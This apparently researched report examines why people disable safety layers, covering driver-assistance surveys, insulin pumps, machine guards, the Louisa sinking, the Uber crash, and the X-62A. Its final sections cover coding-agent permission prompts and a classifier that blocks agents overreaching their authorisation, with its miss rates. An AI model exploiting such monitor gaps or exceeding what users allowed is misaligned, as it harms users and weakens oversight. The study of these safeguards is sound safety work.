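*Car safety tech driving motorists round the bend*, from the British consumer organisation Which?, reports a much higher rate of switching off. Which? surveyed 1,561 UK car owners in January 2025, and 34 per cent said they switched automatic braking off at least some of the time. The figures were 42 per cent for lane-keeping and 46 per cent for speed assistance. Fifty-four per cent of drivers switched off at least one of the five features in the survey.

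In Australia, the insurer AAMI (2025) surveyed 2,007 drivers in June 2025 and found that 18 per cent had ever "dialled down or turned off" a safety feature. When AAMI asked this group which features they had changed, 16 per cent named automatic braking and 45 per cent named lane systems, or about 3 and 8 per cent of all drivers surveyed.

Some press accounts left out this step. Smy wrote in *Australian drivers are turning off "annoying" safety systems, study shows* that 16 per cent of Australian drivers had turned off automatic braking, more than five times the share in AAMI's data. Accounts also differ on why drivers switch features off. Collision Repair Mag's *Safety Switch* credits Monash University with a survey of more than 500 drivers, in which 41 per cent of those who switched features off distrusted the technology and 30 per cent found it irritating. In AAMI's own figures, 13 per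 cent distrusted the technology, 69 per cent chose an answer that combined annoyance, distraction and excessive sensitivity, and 23 per cent said they didn't need the feature.

The three sources counted different things:

| | Cox and colleagues | Which? | AAMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country and date | US, 2023 | UK, January 2025 | Australia, June 2025 |
| What counts as "off" | Off when the owner left the car for service | Switched off at least some of the time | Ever turned off or dialled down |
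| Automatic braking | 7% | 34% | 3% |
| Lane system | 13% | 42% | 8% |

### Why observation and surveys disagree

Much of the gap between the American and British figures could come from drivers who switch a system off only now and then. Suppose a third of drivers turn automatic braking off on one trip in twenty. In a survey, 33 per cent would say they turn it off "some of the time". An observer who checked all the drivers' cars on a random trip would find it off in fewer than 2 per cent.

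The cars also differ. IIHS left out cars that turn the system back on at each start, but a British driver of such a car may switch it off every time they drive. Hyundai told Which? that drivers can deactivate its assistance systems each time they start the car. Most cars sold in the UK use software that also has to meet EU rules, although the UK has not adopted those rules.

AAMI got a much lower figure than Which? despite asking a broader question, whether drivers had *ever* changed a safety feature, so wording can't fully explain the gap. One likely reason is that AAMI's percentages include drivers whose cars have no automatic braking to switch off. Australia made the technology mandatory on all new cars only in March 2025, according to Smy. AAMI also began with a general question that named no feature, so some drivers may have forgotten occasionally switching one off. On the other hand,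 "dialled down" raises AAMI's figure by including drivers who made an alert less sensitive but left it on.

The owners whose cars were observed may not be typical of US drivers. The dealerships were mostly in densely populated areas, and people around Washington have higher incomes and more education than the US average. Owners who use a branded dealership may also be more careful than others. But data from crash recorders give the observers' method some support. In Hondas from 2016 onwards that had crashed, forward collision warning or automatic braking was on just before the crash about twice as often as the lane system. Cox and colleagues note that the rates were nearly identical to those from the 2016 dealership observation.

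The IIHS figures are therefore the better guide to how many American cars have a system permanently off, while the Which? survey better shows that many drivers switch a system off for particular trips. Neither measures the share of driving time with a system off. To measure that, a manufacturer would have to log the setting throughout each journey.

### Annoyance at correct alerts, or false alarms?

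Many of the alerts that annoy drivers are correct under the system's rules. Lane warnings sound much more often than forward collision warnings in normal driving, partly because many drivers change lanes without signalling. The system can't distinguish an unsignalled lane change from an accidental drift, so these warnings are nuisance interventions, like the terrain alerts in Alaska.

Other complaints concern real errors. One driver told Which? that her Hyundai i20 had shown an 80 mph limit in a 30 mph zone and had corrected her steering when she crossed the centre line to get round parked cars. The speed reading was wrong, while the steering correction followed the system's rule in a situation it didn't fit. A motoring expert at Which? reported that cars had braked for crossroads that didn't exist, which is a false alarm in the strict sense.

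Surveys rarely separate complaints about false alarms from complaints about correct but annoying ones. The most popular answer in AAMI's survey covered features that were annoying or distracting because they "kept beeping or flashing", as well as features that were too sensitive and beeped when the car was nowhere near a collision. A driver tired of correct lane warnings would have chosen the same answer as one whose parking sensor reacted to nothing, so the 69 per cent who chose it can't all be counted as complaining about false alarms. In the Which? survey, half of the drivers who switched off lane-keeping called it dangerous, annoying or distracting, but any of these words could describe a correct intervention or a mistaken one.

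No study that Cox and colleagues review compares a car's measured false-alarm rate with how often its owners switch the system off. Several come close:

- In a 2016 driving-simulator study by Navarro and colleagues, drivers found a lane warning more pleasant when it gave fewer false warnings. This measured opinion, not use.
- Kidd and Reagan found in 2019 that drivers who thought a lane system detected the lines consistently were more likely to say they would always keep it on. This measured perceived reliability and intention.
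- Reagan and colleagues compared the performance of lane-departure prevention systems with their observed use, also in 2019. Drivers more often kept on the systems that steered earlier and prevented more drifts. This measured actual use, but not false alarms.

The last result conflicts with a warning from Yousif Al-Ani, an engineer at Thatcham Research, which assesses cars for insurers. According to Smy, he told Which? that a car set to intervene sooner is safer to insure but "more annoying to drive". He may be right about braking but wrong about lane-keeping. An early steering correction can be gentle and still work, whereas a late one may startle the driver without keeping the car in its lane. Early braking, however, slows the car even if the driver was about to steer around the obstacle.

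Software updates could provide the missing evidence. The Chinese manufacturer Leapmotor recalibrated some assistance functions on its C10 in Australia after drivers and journalists complained that the functions were too sensitive, and Mitsubishi made the driver monitoring in its Triton pickup less sensitive in 2024. A manufacturer that recorded false alarms and switch settings before and after such an update could see whether the same owners began to leave the system on. NHTSA's investigations of unneeded braking can't answer this because they count complaints rather than switch settings.

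### Rules on off switches and unneeded braking

The United States has adopted a standard for automatic braking, but manufacturers don't have to meet it yet. NHTSA issued it in May 2024 and gave most manufacturers until 1 September 2029 to fit compliant systems to new cars and light trucks. The car makers' trade association challenged the standard in court in January 2025, and the court paused the case the next month while the government reviewed the rule (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, 2026).

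In November 2026, NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* announced a proposal to move the deadline from 2029 to September 2031. Despite the title, the 2029 deadline stands unless NHTSA adopts the change. For now, American manufacturers decide whether a driver can turn automatic braking off, and those in the IIHS study have mostly removed the setting that keeps it off, without a binding rule.

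The standard requires a car to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at speeds of up to 62 mph, and to brake automatically at up to 90 mph if a collision is imminent. With the brakes from the earlier example (8 m/s² after a delay of 0.2 seconds), a car travelling at 62 mph has to start braking more than 50 m from a stationary vehicle. At that distance, a driver who plans to change lanes still has almost two seconds to do so. A system that must prevent every collision at higher speeds therefore has to act more often before the driver's intention is clear.

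The manufacturers' association makes a similar argument. Its president said in 2024 that the rule would "endlessly – and unnecessarily – frustrate drivers". *NHTSA Proposes Delaying Mandatory Automatic Emergency Braking Requirements Until 2031* (Jacob, 2026) reports that the standard does include tests intended to limit false activations. NHTSA has now asked for data on false-positive braking and the risks of unexpected braking, but its stated reason for the delay is mainly missed interventions. In preliminary tests, cars from model year 2025 did not consistently avoid contact at high speed or in poor light. *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) quotes a road-safety group that calls the delay unnecessary and dangerous.

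The European Union has gone further by requiring speed assistance. The European Transport Safety Council's *Euro NCAP* (2026) dates the requirement to 2022 for new vehicle types, and IIHS reports that it now applies to all new vehicles. The car must show a visual alert and can follow it with a sound or vibration if the driver doesn't slow down. Drivers can switch the system off, but it must come back on at the next start. As with a self-releasing terrain switch, people who dislike it may get into the habit of turning it off every time.

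Euro NCAP, an independent programme that rates the safety of new cars, adds a commercial incentive because manufacturers compete for its voluntary star ratings. An early version of its new protocol, *Safe Driving Vehicle Assistance* (2024), defined "Default-ON" as a function that switches back on at the start of every journey and that a driver can't switch off with a single push of a button. This definition combines the European reset with the extra effort to switch off that was associated with higher use in the IIHS study.

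Since 2026, Euro NCAP has also tested whether speed assistance is accurate on ordinary roads. According to its *On-road driving*, each model now covers more than 2,000 km in at least three countries, up from a route of about 100 km. Sensors on the car establish the true speed limit, and testers log every reaction of the system. Unlike a reset rule or a hidden menu, this test gives manufacturers a reason to reduce wrong readings. Testers still assess automatic braking and lane-keeping on closed tracks, which largely lack the shadows, bends and parked cars that cause unneeded interventions. The speed-assistance logs could supply an error rate for each model, which studies of drivers switching systems off have lacked.

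## Do patients and machine operators keep automatic safeguards in use?

Many patients and machine operators stop using automatic safeguards. About a third of the people who started on the first commercial automated insulin system gave it up within a year, and a 2004 German survey estimated that more than a third of the guards on metalworking machines were bypassed. False alarms explain only part of this. People also gave up safeguards that worked as designed, because the safeguards disrupted their sleep, took up their time or blocked their view of their work.

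### How an insulin pump hands control back

People with type 1 diabetes have to take insulin, and too much of it can push blood glucose dangerously low. An automated insulin delivery system connects a wearable glucose sensor to an insulin pump. The first one on the market was the Medtronic MiniMed 670G, released in 2016, according to *Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery Systems*. Engineers call it a hybrid system because it controls only the background flow of insulin, and the user has to enter every meal.

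*Current Diabetes Technology* describes how the 670G works. In automatic mode, the pump adjusts the background flow of insulin every five minutes according to the sensor reading. It also has a shield, which stops the insulin up to 30 minutes before glucose would reach a preset low limit and restarts it once glucose has recovered. To guard against a faulty sensor reading, the user has to prick a finger and enter the result every 12 hours and whenever the pump prompts for it, which adds up to at least 14 finger pricks a week.

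If the user misses one of these checks, the system can no longer rely on its sensor, so it switches to a fixed background dose called Safe Basal, which acts as the backup controller. If the problem continues, the system leaves automatic mode, and the user, who may be asleep, has to manage the insulin by hand.

### How many people stopped

*Closed-loop systems*, a review of users' experiences, reports that 33 per cent of adults had stopped using the 670G insulin delivery system after 12 months, and 30 per cent of children after six months. *The Psychological Implications of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems in Type 1 Diabetes Care* reports that up to a third of users of a first-generation system abandoned automatic mode within three to six months. In one demographically diverse group of adults, 31 per cent never switched automatic mode on.

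Other people kept their system but used it less. *Evaluation of real-life clinical outcomes in Australian youth with type 1 diabetes* followed 71 children who started on a hybrid system in routine care. Ten stopped using it. Average time in automatic mode fell from 78 per cent at four weeks to 63 per cent at six months. The time children wore a working sensor fell by only 6 percentage points over the same period, so missing sensor data can't explain the whole drop. These percentages don't show whether the children switched automatic mode off or the system dropped out of it.

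Trials report higher use. In *Safety Evaluation of the MiniMed 670G System in Children 7–13 Years of Age*, 105 children used automatic mode for a median of 81 per cent of the time, but the trial lasted only three months, and families who volunteer are probably more motivated than most. In some groups outside trials, average use had fallen to 50 per cent by six months.

### Alarms, upkeep and cost

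According to *Closed-loop systems*, people stopped using the 670G mainly because of sensor error alerts, the work of finger pricks and calibration, and too many alarms. The review of psychological effects also lists problems with insurance and supplies, discomfort from wearing the devices, and disappointment when glucose control improved less than users had hoped.

These reasons overlap, so it is hard to say how many people left because of alarms. An inaccurate sensor causes both false alarms and extra finger pricks, and a user could describe the same bad night as "sensor trouble", "too much work" or "too many alarms".

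*Effect of nationwide reimbursement of real-time continuous glucose monitoring on HbA1c* followed 75 children who wore glucose sensors without automatic dosing. Over two years, 25 of them stopped using the sensor. Excessive alarms were the most common specific reason, but only seven of the 25 gave it. Five cited technical problems and five saw too little benefit. The health system paid for the sensors, so cost is unlikely to have made many families stop.

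Pump records can show whether a user switched automatic mode off or the system forced an exit. *Safety and Glycemic Outcomes During the MiniMed Advanced Hybrid Closed-Loop System Pivotal Trial* reports both for the 670G's successor. Automatic mode ended 1.2 times per person per week on average. Users switched it off themselves 0.3 times a week. Overdue upkeep ended it more often, 0.3 times a week because of a missing calibration and 0.2 times because the sensor had expired.

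A request for a missing calibration is not a false alarm, because the system lacks information it needs. But a patient who has to get up for a blood test loses as much sleep as they would from a false alarm. About a quarter of all exits happened overnight, or roughly one per person every three weeks.

### What changed in newer systems

The FLAIR trial compared the 670G with its successor, the 780G, in adolescents and young adults. *New closed-loop insulin systems* reports that the 780G produced fewer alerts and kept glucose in the target range for longer, while time spent with low glucose was about the same.

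People also seem to leave the newer system, the 780G, on. Participants in its pivotal trial spent over 94 per cent of the time in automatic mode. In *Impact on glucometric variables and quality of life*, 28 children and adolescents were in automatic mode 99.8 per cent of the time two days after they had settled into it. That study is small, and the figure comes from the first days of use, when the 670G's users also stayed in automatic mode the most. The 780G also corrects high glucose automatically and offers adjustable targets, so better results may have kept people using it as much as the quieter alarms did.

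Users of Loop, an open-source system that people set up themselves, also tended to continue. *A Real-World Prospective Study of the Safety and Effectiveness of the Loop* followed 558 of them for six months. Fifteen (3 per cent) were known to have stopped, and another 62 stopped sending data for unknown reasons, so the share who stopped is between 3 and 14 per cent. However, people who set up their own system are unusually committed, so their persistence is weak evidence of how ordinary patients would respond to the same alerts.

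Automated insulin systems resemble shielded learned controllers more closely than cockpit warnings do, because an automatic controller doses the insulin and automatic checks limit it. But the 670G's controller uses a formula that engineers designed and that adjusts to each user, not a trained neural network. Users who stopped automatic dosing also gave up the controller but not necessarily the shield, because in manual mode the pump can still stop insulin before blood sugar falls too low. Burdensome safety checks around a neural network could likewise lead users to stop using the network rather than disable the checks.

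### Machine guards that get in the way

Many factory machines have a door in front of the moving parts, with a switch that stops the machine when the door opens. This switch, called an interlock, is a simple shield. Some interlocks sense a small metal key fixed to the door. An operator can unscrew the key, leave it in the switch, and run the machine with the door open.

*Bypassing of protective devices on machinery* (Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues, 2006) investigated how often people bypass these devices and why. The researchers first collected 940 questionnaires, about 65 per cent from inspectors and safety specialists and the rest from other people attending training courses. On average, respondents thought that 14 per cent of protective devices were permanently bypassed and another 23 per cent temporarily (Lüken, Paridon and Windemuth, 2006, *Bypassing and defeating protective devices of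 machines*).

The total of 37 per cent is an average of respondents' estimates, not a count of devices. The questionnaire, published by DGUV, the umbrella body of Germany's accident insurers, asks for each percentage "in your opinion". Later accounts often leave this out. For example, KANBrief's *Machine safety* (2012) says the study showed that around 37 per cent of devices are defeated. The companies' own safety specialists gave a lower estimate of just under a third.

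For the second part of the study, inspectors documented 202 bypassed devices that they found on factory visits or staff pointed out. The sample shows why operators bypassed devices but not how common the practice is, because every case began with a bypassed device. It also probably contains too many of the bypasses that are easy to see. In DGUV's full report, 23 per cent of the operators said bypassing made the work faster, 12 per cent wanted to watch the process, about 8 per cent wanted to clear faults more efficiently, and roughly 9 per cent said they could not do the job any other way.

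Inspectors often found that the machine's design left operators little choice but to bypass the guard. Of the machines whose guards were bypassed for setting up or automatic running, 30 to 40 per cent had no safe way to do the task with the guard working. For example, a machinist may have to see where a tool touches the metal, but a closed steel door blocks the view and opening it stops the tool.

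None of these reasons involves a false alarm. When the door was open, the operator could reach the moving parts, so stopping the machine was the correct response. On a scale from 1 to 6, however, operators rated the risk created by the bypass at only 2.5 on average, while inspectors rated it at 4.2. Twenty-seven accidents and 13 near misses had happened on these machines, although the bypass did not necessarily cause all of them.

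Bypassing a guard took about 12 minutes on average and usually required no special tool. In 19 cases, the manufacturer's own technicians had shown the staff how to do it. Most bypasses were easy to reverse, but when operators had bypassed a guard for one particular task, they left it bypassed for normal running in more than two-thirds of cases. A temporary override could also stay in place with the terrain switch in Alaska.

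### Has bypassing become less common?

The insurers repeated the survey online between 2020 and 2022, and published the results as DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards* (2024). The new total looks lower, but the two surveys measured different things:

| | 2004 survey | 2020–22 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 940 | 839 |
| Industries | Metalworking | All |
| What respondents estimated | Share of protective devices | Share of machines |
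| Bypassed permanently | 14% | 10% |
| Bypassed temporarily | 23% | 17% |
| Total | 37% | 27% (40% in wood and metal) |

The figure for wood and metal companies is the most comparable to the one from the 2004 survey, and it is no lower. But a machine counts as bypassed if even one of its guards is bypassed. If ten machines have four guards each, and operators bypass one guard on each of four machines, then 40 per cent of the machines are affected but only 10 per cent of the guards. The surveys therefore can't show whether bypassing has declined, though 57 per cent of the later respondents believed it had.

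The later survey supports the idea that operators bypass guards because they get in the way. Forty-five per cent of respondents said that people frequently or permanently defeat movable guards such as doors, but only 15 per cent said so of light barriers, two-hand controls and pressure-sensitive mats. A light barrier stops the machine as a door switch does, but leaves the operator's view clear. The tasks respondents named most often were fault-finding (63 per cent), setting up (52 per cent) and repair (51 per cent), which all require someone to watch the machine closely while it moves.

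Respondents also reported more bypassing in companies where managers tolerated it, estimating that it affected 33 per cent of machines, compared with 23 per cent elsewhere. The same people answered both questions, so someone with a low opinion of a company may have rated it badly on both.

An interlock is much simpler than a shield around a learned controller because it applies one fixed rule and doesn't predict anything. The closest equivalent might be a warehouse robot that stops whenever a worker enters its area. If staff have to enter 50 times a day to clear jammed boxes, they have a reason to bypass the sensor even if every stop is correct.

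### The flood alarm on the *Louisa*

In April 2016, the fishing boat *Louisa* flooded at anchor off the Scottish island of Mingulay while its four crew slept, and three of them died. In *A Framework for Selecting and Assessing Wearable Sensors Deployed in Safety Critical Scenarios*, Houghton, Martinetti and Majumdar (2024) attribute the accident to excessive false alarms, which they say had woken the crew and led them to deactivate the alarm.

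According to the UK Marine Accident Investigation Branch's *Report on the investigation of the foundering of the fishing vessel Louisa* (2017), the boat's alarm had float switches at the bottom of the hold and the engine room. Small amounts of melt water from the refrigerated bait lockers regularly collected in the hold and set off the alarm when the boat rolled. The sounder in the crew's cabin kept waking them, so they disabled it.

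The switch had therefore detected real water, but not a flood. Its alarms were false if the hazard is defined as flooding, and nuisance alarms if it is defined as water in the hold. MAIB's summary, *Sinking of vivier creel boat Louisa with loss of 3 lives* (2017), does not classify the alarms as either, and says that the sounder was disabled "to prevent routine disturbance".

The crew had silenced only the cabin sounder, but the main alarm panel was in the wheelhouse, where nobody was on watch that night. The owners had added the cabin sounder after an earlier engine-room flood so that the alarm would reach a sleeping crew.

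MAIB concluded that the water probably came from a deck hose left running by the crew, who were exhausted after working about 20 hours a day for four days. At the pump's full rate, the hold would have taken about an hour to fill to a dangerous level. A little melt water was enough to trigger the alarm, so a working sounder would probably have woken the crew with much of that hour left. Other failures also contributed to the deaths. The liferaft did not inflate because its gas cylinder was empty, the lifejackets did not keep the men's faces out of the water, and the coastguard was slow to send help.

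The *Louisa* is the least similar of the three cases to a shield around a learned controller. Its alarm only gave a warning, and it monitored the boat's hold, not a controller's decisions. The case is also a single accident, so we can't tell from it how many crews silence their alarms and come to no harm.

### When the intervention is correct but still unwelcome

The evidence on machine guards shows that correct interventions can be enough to make people defeat a safeguard. Whether they matter as much as false ones is unclear, because none of these studies measured both for the same users. An insulin pump manufacturer could compare them by classifying each alert as a sensor error, a justified maintenance request or a genuine glucose warning, and then checking which kind best predicts who stops using the safeguard.

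The distinction matters to engineers because better detection removes only the errors. A more accurate sensor would spare a patient some false alerts, and a float switch that distinguished melt water from a flood would have let the *Louisa*'s crew sleep. But even a perfect interlock would stop the machine every time the machinist opened the door.

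## Have developers and users of learned systems switched their safety layers off?

Both developers and users have switched safety layers off. Uber's engineers weakened one safety layer on a self-driving test car and turned off another before the car killed a pedestrian in 2018. Many people who use AI coding agents skip the prompts that would let them stop a dangerous command. No one has published a count of false alarms for either case, so it is hard to tell how much false alarms contributed to these decisions.

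### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo XC90 controlled by Uber's experimental driving system killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat behind the wheel to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The NTSB describes the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Systems of this kind usually recognise objects with trained neural networks, although Uber's emergency braking followed fixed rules.

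The sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, with the car travelling at 44 mph. The software then kept changing its classification of her:

| Seconds before impact | Classified as | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Not moving |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Not moving |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Along the next lane or not moving |
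| 2.6 | Bicycle | Not moving |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Not moving, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path |

Each time the software reclassified the pedestrian, it discarded her earlier positions, so it never detected that she was walking across the road. It also wasn't designed to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk, although Uber's operators told investigators that they encountered such pedestrians. At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around her. By 1.2 seconds, that was no longer possible, and it registered an emergency.

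### One second without braking

Uber defined an emergency as any situation where avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s², or braking that built up faster than 5 m/s² per second. In an emergency the software began "action suppression", holding back the brakes for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path, or until the operator took over. Uber told investigators it added the delay because false alarms could otherwise cause extreme manoeuvres. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber relied mainly on the operator in such situations, yet the car didn't alert her when the delay began.

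During that second the car covered about 19 m. It slowed from 43 to about 40 mph, but only because it had a turn coming up. The delay ended 0.2 seconds before impact. The software was designed to brake hard only if that would prevent a collision, not just to make an impact less severe. It was too late to prevent this one, so the software sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown. The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

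The operator had been looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show, until about a second before the crash. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause and Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of its operators as contributing factors. It also cited research showing that people are worse at noticing a system's failures when failures are rare. Operators can therefore stop paying attention because a system rarely fails, as well as because it raises too many alarms.

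### Would earlier braking have prevented the death?

The NTSB accepted that a short delay might be reasonable in an experimental system, where engineers expect false alarms. But it concluded that not braking hard when a crash was unavoidable had increased the risk of testing on public roads, and that some of Uber's later changes could have affected the outcome if made earlier.

The recorded speeds suggest that removing the delay alone would not have prevented the collision. The car was about 22 m from the point of impact when the delay began. Uber limited how quickly braking could build up, so the car needed more than a second to reach a deceleration of 7 m/s² and would still have hit the woman at roughly 30 to 35 mph. With the higher limit that Uber adopted later, it would have hit her at a little over 20 mph. These estimates assume that the brakes respond at once and that she is still in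 the car's path. The larger failure came earlier, in the 4.4 seconds the system took to register an emergency after detecting her.

### Volvo's braking was a separate layer

The car also had Volvo's collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians, but both switched off automatically whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo and Uber said this was because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and would probably have misread each other's signals, and because the car's brake module had no rule for choosing between two braking commands. Misread signals could have caused unneeded braking, but neither company said that Volvo's system had produced false alarms. Fear of false alarms therefore explains why Uber's braking was limited, but not why Volvo's was switched off.

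Volvo later simulated the crash with its own system switched on, using 20 variations of the woman's movement. The simulated car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. It started braking 1.4 seconds before the original moment of impact, only 0.2 seconds earlier than Uber's software registered the emergency. Volvo's system therefore did better largely because it braked hard straight away, which gave the woman time to walk clear. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, but in a track test by Thatcham Research, a standard XC90 also avoided the dummy or slowed sharply before hitting it.

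Uber resumed testing in December 2018 with both layers changed. It moved its radars to another frequency, kept Volvo's warning and braking on, and worked out with Volvo which system's braking command should take priority. In its own software, it gradually shortened the suppression period, then removed it. The new software could brake hard even if a crash was unavoidable, and it kept an object's earlier positions when the classification changed. Uber also returned to a crew of two, which it had cut to one about five months before the crash.

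Uber reported that false alarms had not increased since it removed the delay. The delay may still have reduced false alarms in earlier testing, since the new tests were much easier and the recognition software had improved in the meantime. The new tests took place on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. At that speed a car braking at 7 m/s² stops in about 9 m, compared with 29 m at 45 mph, so far fewer objects are close enough to trigger an emergency. The NTSB's technical report gives no false-alarm rate from before or after the change.

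### Learned controllers in a fighter aircraft

The US Air Force put more layers around the learned controllers it flew on the X-62A VISTA, a modified two-seat F-16. The Air Force Research Laboratory says that in the first tests, AI agents flew against simulated opponents while staying inside real airspace boundaries. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *USAF First AI Against Human Dogfights* dates these flights to late 2022 and reports that the agents had taught themselves to dogfight in "billions" of simulations. They later flew mock dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. According to Edwards Air Force Base, the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 mph, and the teams practised defensive manoeuvres before attacks.

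Hobbs and colleagues' plan for the wingman includes the F-16's built-in switch, which turns off an experimental controller if it leaves its permitted part of the aircraft's flight range. These "safety trips" happen early enough to leave the safety pilot room to recover. Safety pilots can also disengage the controller themselves.

The Aviationist's *AI Flew X-62 VISTA During Simulated Dogfight Against Manned F-16* (2024) cites the Air Force as saying that nobody used the safety switch during the X-62's simulated dogfights. Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI flown fighter jet* (2024) reports that the two pilots on board never had to take over. When Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall flew in the aircraft, neither he nor the safety pilot touched the controls, according to the 310th Space Wing's *SECAF Kendall experiences VISTA of future flight test at Edwards AFB*.

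These statements cover only what the pilots did. A safety trip can end a manoeuvre without anyone deciding to intervene, and no one appears to have published a count of such trips, needed or not. Edwards also reports only 21 flights, so even if none involved a takeover, the true takeover rate could be as high as 13 per cent of flights.

Researchers have also tested more refined shields for the X-62A, but in the published tests the learned controller flew in simulation and a human flew the real aircraft. In *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024), a neural network trained by trial and error flew a computer model of the aircraft. The shield kept the model within its safety limits after the researchers tuned its settings. In *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026) tested a shield on the real aircraft with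 a human pilot in place of the network. That shield blends commands as AutoSafe does, and measures danger by simulating a backup manoeuvre and finding the point at which the aircraft would come closest to breaking a limit.

In 14 test scenarios over five flights, the shield kept the aircraft within its limits on g-force, altitude and location, even when the pilot deliberately tried to break them. Tests like these show whether a shield acts when it should, but measuring how often it acts needlessly would also require running it during ordinary flying.

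An earlier project on the same aircraft used a method that could supply such a count. Hobbs and colleagues describe the Have Raider test, in which an automatic system for avoiding mid-air collisions only logged the times it would have taken over, and the safety pilot remained responsible for avoiding collisions. The test used a conventional controller, but the same kind of log would work for a neural network.

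### Permission prompts for software agents

A coding agent is a language model that can run commands and edit files on a user's computer, so it can also delete the wrong files or publish a password. Anthropic's agent, Claude Code, was originally set up to ask the user before it ran a command or changed a file. This permission prompt acts as a shield, except that a person has to judge each action.

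Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93 per cent of permission prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97 per cent. Users can also avoid the prompts by clicking "don't ask again", writing a rule that always allows certain commands, or starting the agent in a mode that bypasses all prompts. Sixty-two per cent of users had used the bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. Twenty-five per cent of interactive sessions started with prompts bypassed. As in the surveys of drivers, more people had switched the protection off at some time than had it off in any one session.

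More experienced users bypass approvals more often. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals about 20 per cent of the time, rising to over 40 per cent by 750 sessions. The analysis covered people who had signed up since 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions when Anthropic published the figures in February had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have wanted fewer prompts from the start.

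### Fatigue, trust or convenience?

Anthropic interprets the high approval rate as a sign that people click through prompts without reading them, but if 97 per cent of commands are harmless, a perfectly attentive user would also approve 97 per cent. Anthropic points out that users reject 39 per cent of the agent's plans, which suggests that they read plans. But people may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so the difference between the two rates doesn't show how many dangerous commands they overlook.

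The best evidence for fatigue comes from an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked with the agent on coding tasks, without knowing what the study was measuring. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did not run anything harmful. 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

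That decline is consistent with fatigue, but fatigue within the session can't explain why about five out of six testers approved the command early on. They may have already had the habit of clicking "approve", failed to recognise the danger, or cared less because the code wasn't theirs. The decline could also reflect which testers got that far. Someone who approves prompts without reading them gets through more of them, so careless testers may have been more common among those who had already seen 50. Anthropic doesn't say whether it set the number of earlier prompts at random.

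Anthropic's autonomy study gives more support to the trust explanation. Experienced users interrupted the agent in about 9 per cent of turns (single stretches of work by the agent), compared with 5 per cent for new users. Anthropic suggests that experienced users have moved from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when necessary. But someone who has turned off the prompts can stop the agent only by interrupting it, so interruptions would rise even if people watched no more closely. Most of the interruptions probably had little to do with safety, since the most common reasons were to add technical information or corrections (32 per cent) and because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17 per cent).

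Even if experienced users trust the agent more, that trust may not be justified. To judge whether it is, we would need to compare the rate of serious harm in sessions where users bypassed the prompts with the rate in similar sessions where they kept them. Anthropic's posts don't include that comparison.

Convenience could explain much of the pattern without fatigue or trust. Claude Code required manual approval by default, and Anthropic acknowledges that some users may have changed the setting to suit themselves as they learned the product. A user who bypasses prompts from the start of a session hasn't tired of them during that session, though they may have in earlier ones. The experiment supports fatigue as one cause, but the usage figures are consistent with fatigue, trust or convenience.

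### A classifier that blocks actions

Anthropic responded by taking most of these decisions away from the user. In auto mode, a language model classifier checks the agent's riskier actions and blocks those that seem dangerous or that the user hasn't authorised. Edits inside the user's project and actions that only read files skip this check. Auto mode also suspends users' broadest "always allow" rules, because they would let the most dangerous commands bypass the classifier. It became the default for new sessions on Anthropic's individual and team plans in August 2026.

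The classifier works in two stages. A fast filter gives a yes-or-no answer and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, a slower check reasons about the same information and makes the final decision. Anthropic tested both stages on 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents and on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted:

| | Harmless actions blocked | Overreaching actions missed |
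|---|---|---|
| Fast filter only | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The slower check removes about 19 out of 20 false alarms but lets more than twice as many dangerous actions through. The miss rate is uncertain because it is based on only 52 cases. If the classifier missed nine, the 95 per cent confidence interval is about 9 to 30 per cent. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had approved. For example, a request to "clean up" some work might not include permission to overwrite its history.

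Even a false-positive rate of 0.4 per cent can mean that most blocks are mistaken. If one action in 1,000 were dangerous (an invented figure), the full system would block about eight dangerous actions and 40 harmless ones out of every 10,000, so 17 per cent of its blocks would be right. With the fast filter alone, only about 1 per cent would be right.

A mistaken block disturbs the user much less than an unneeded prompt does. The agent receives the reason for the block and usually finds another way to do the task. The user has to step in only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. Users therefore have less reason to switch off the classifier than drivers have to switch off automatic braking when their car brakes for a shadow. But if the agent runs without a user present, reaching either limit ends the task.

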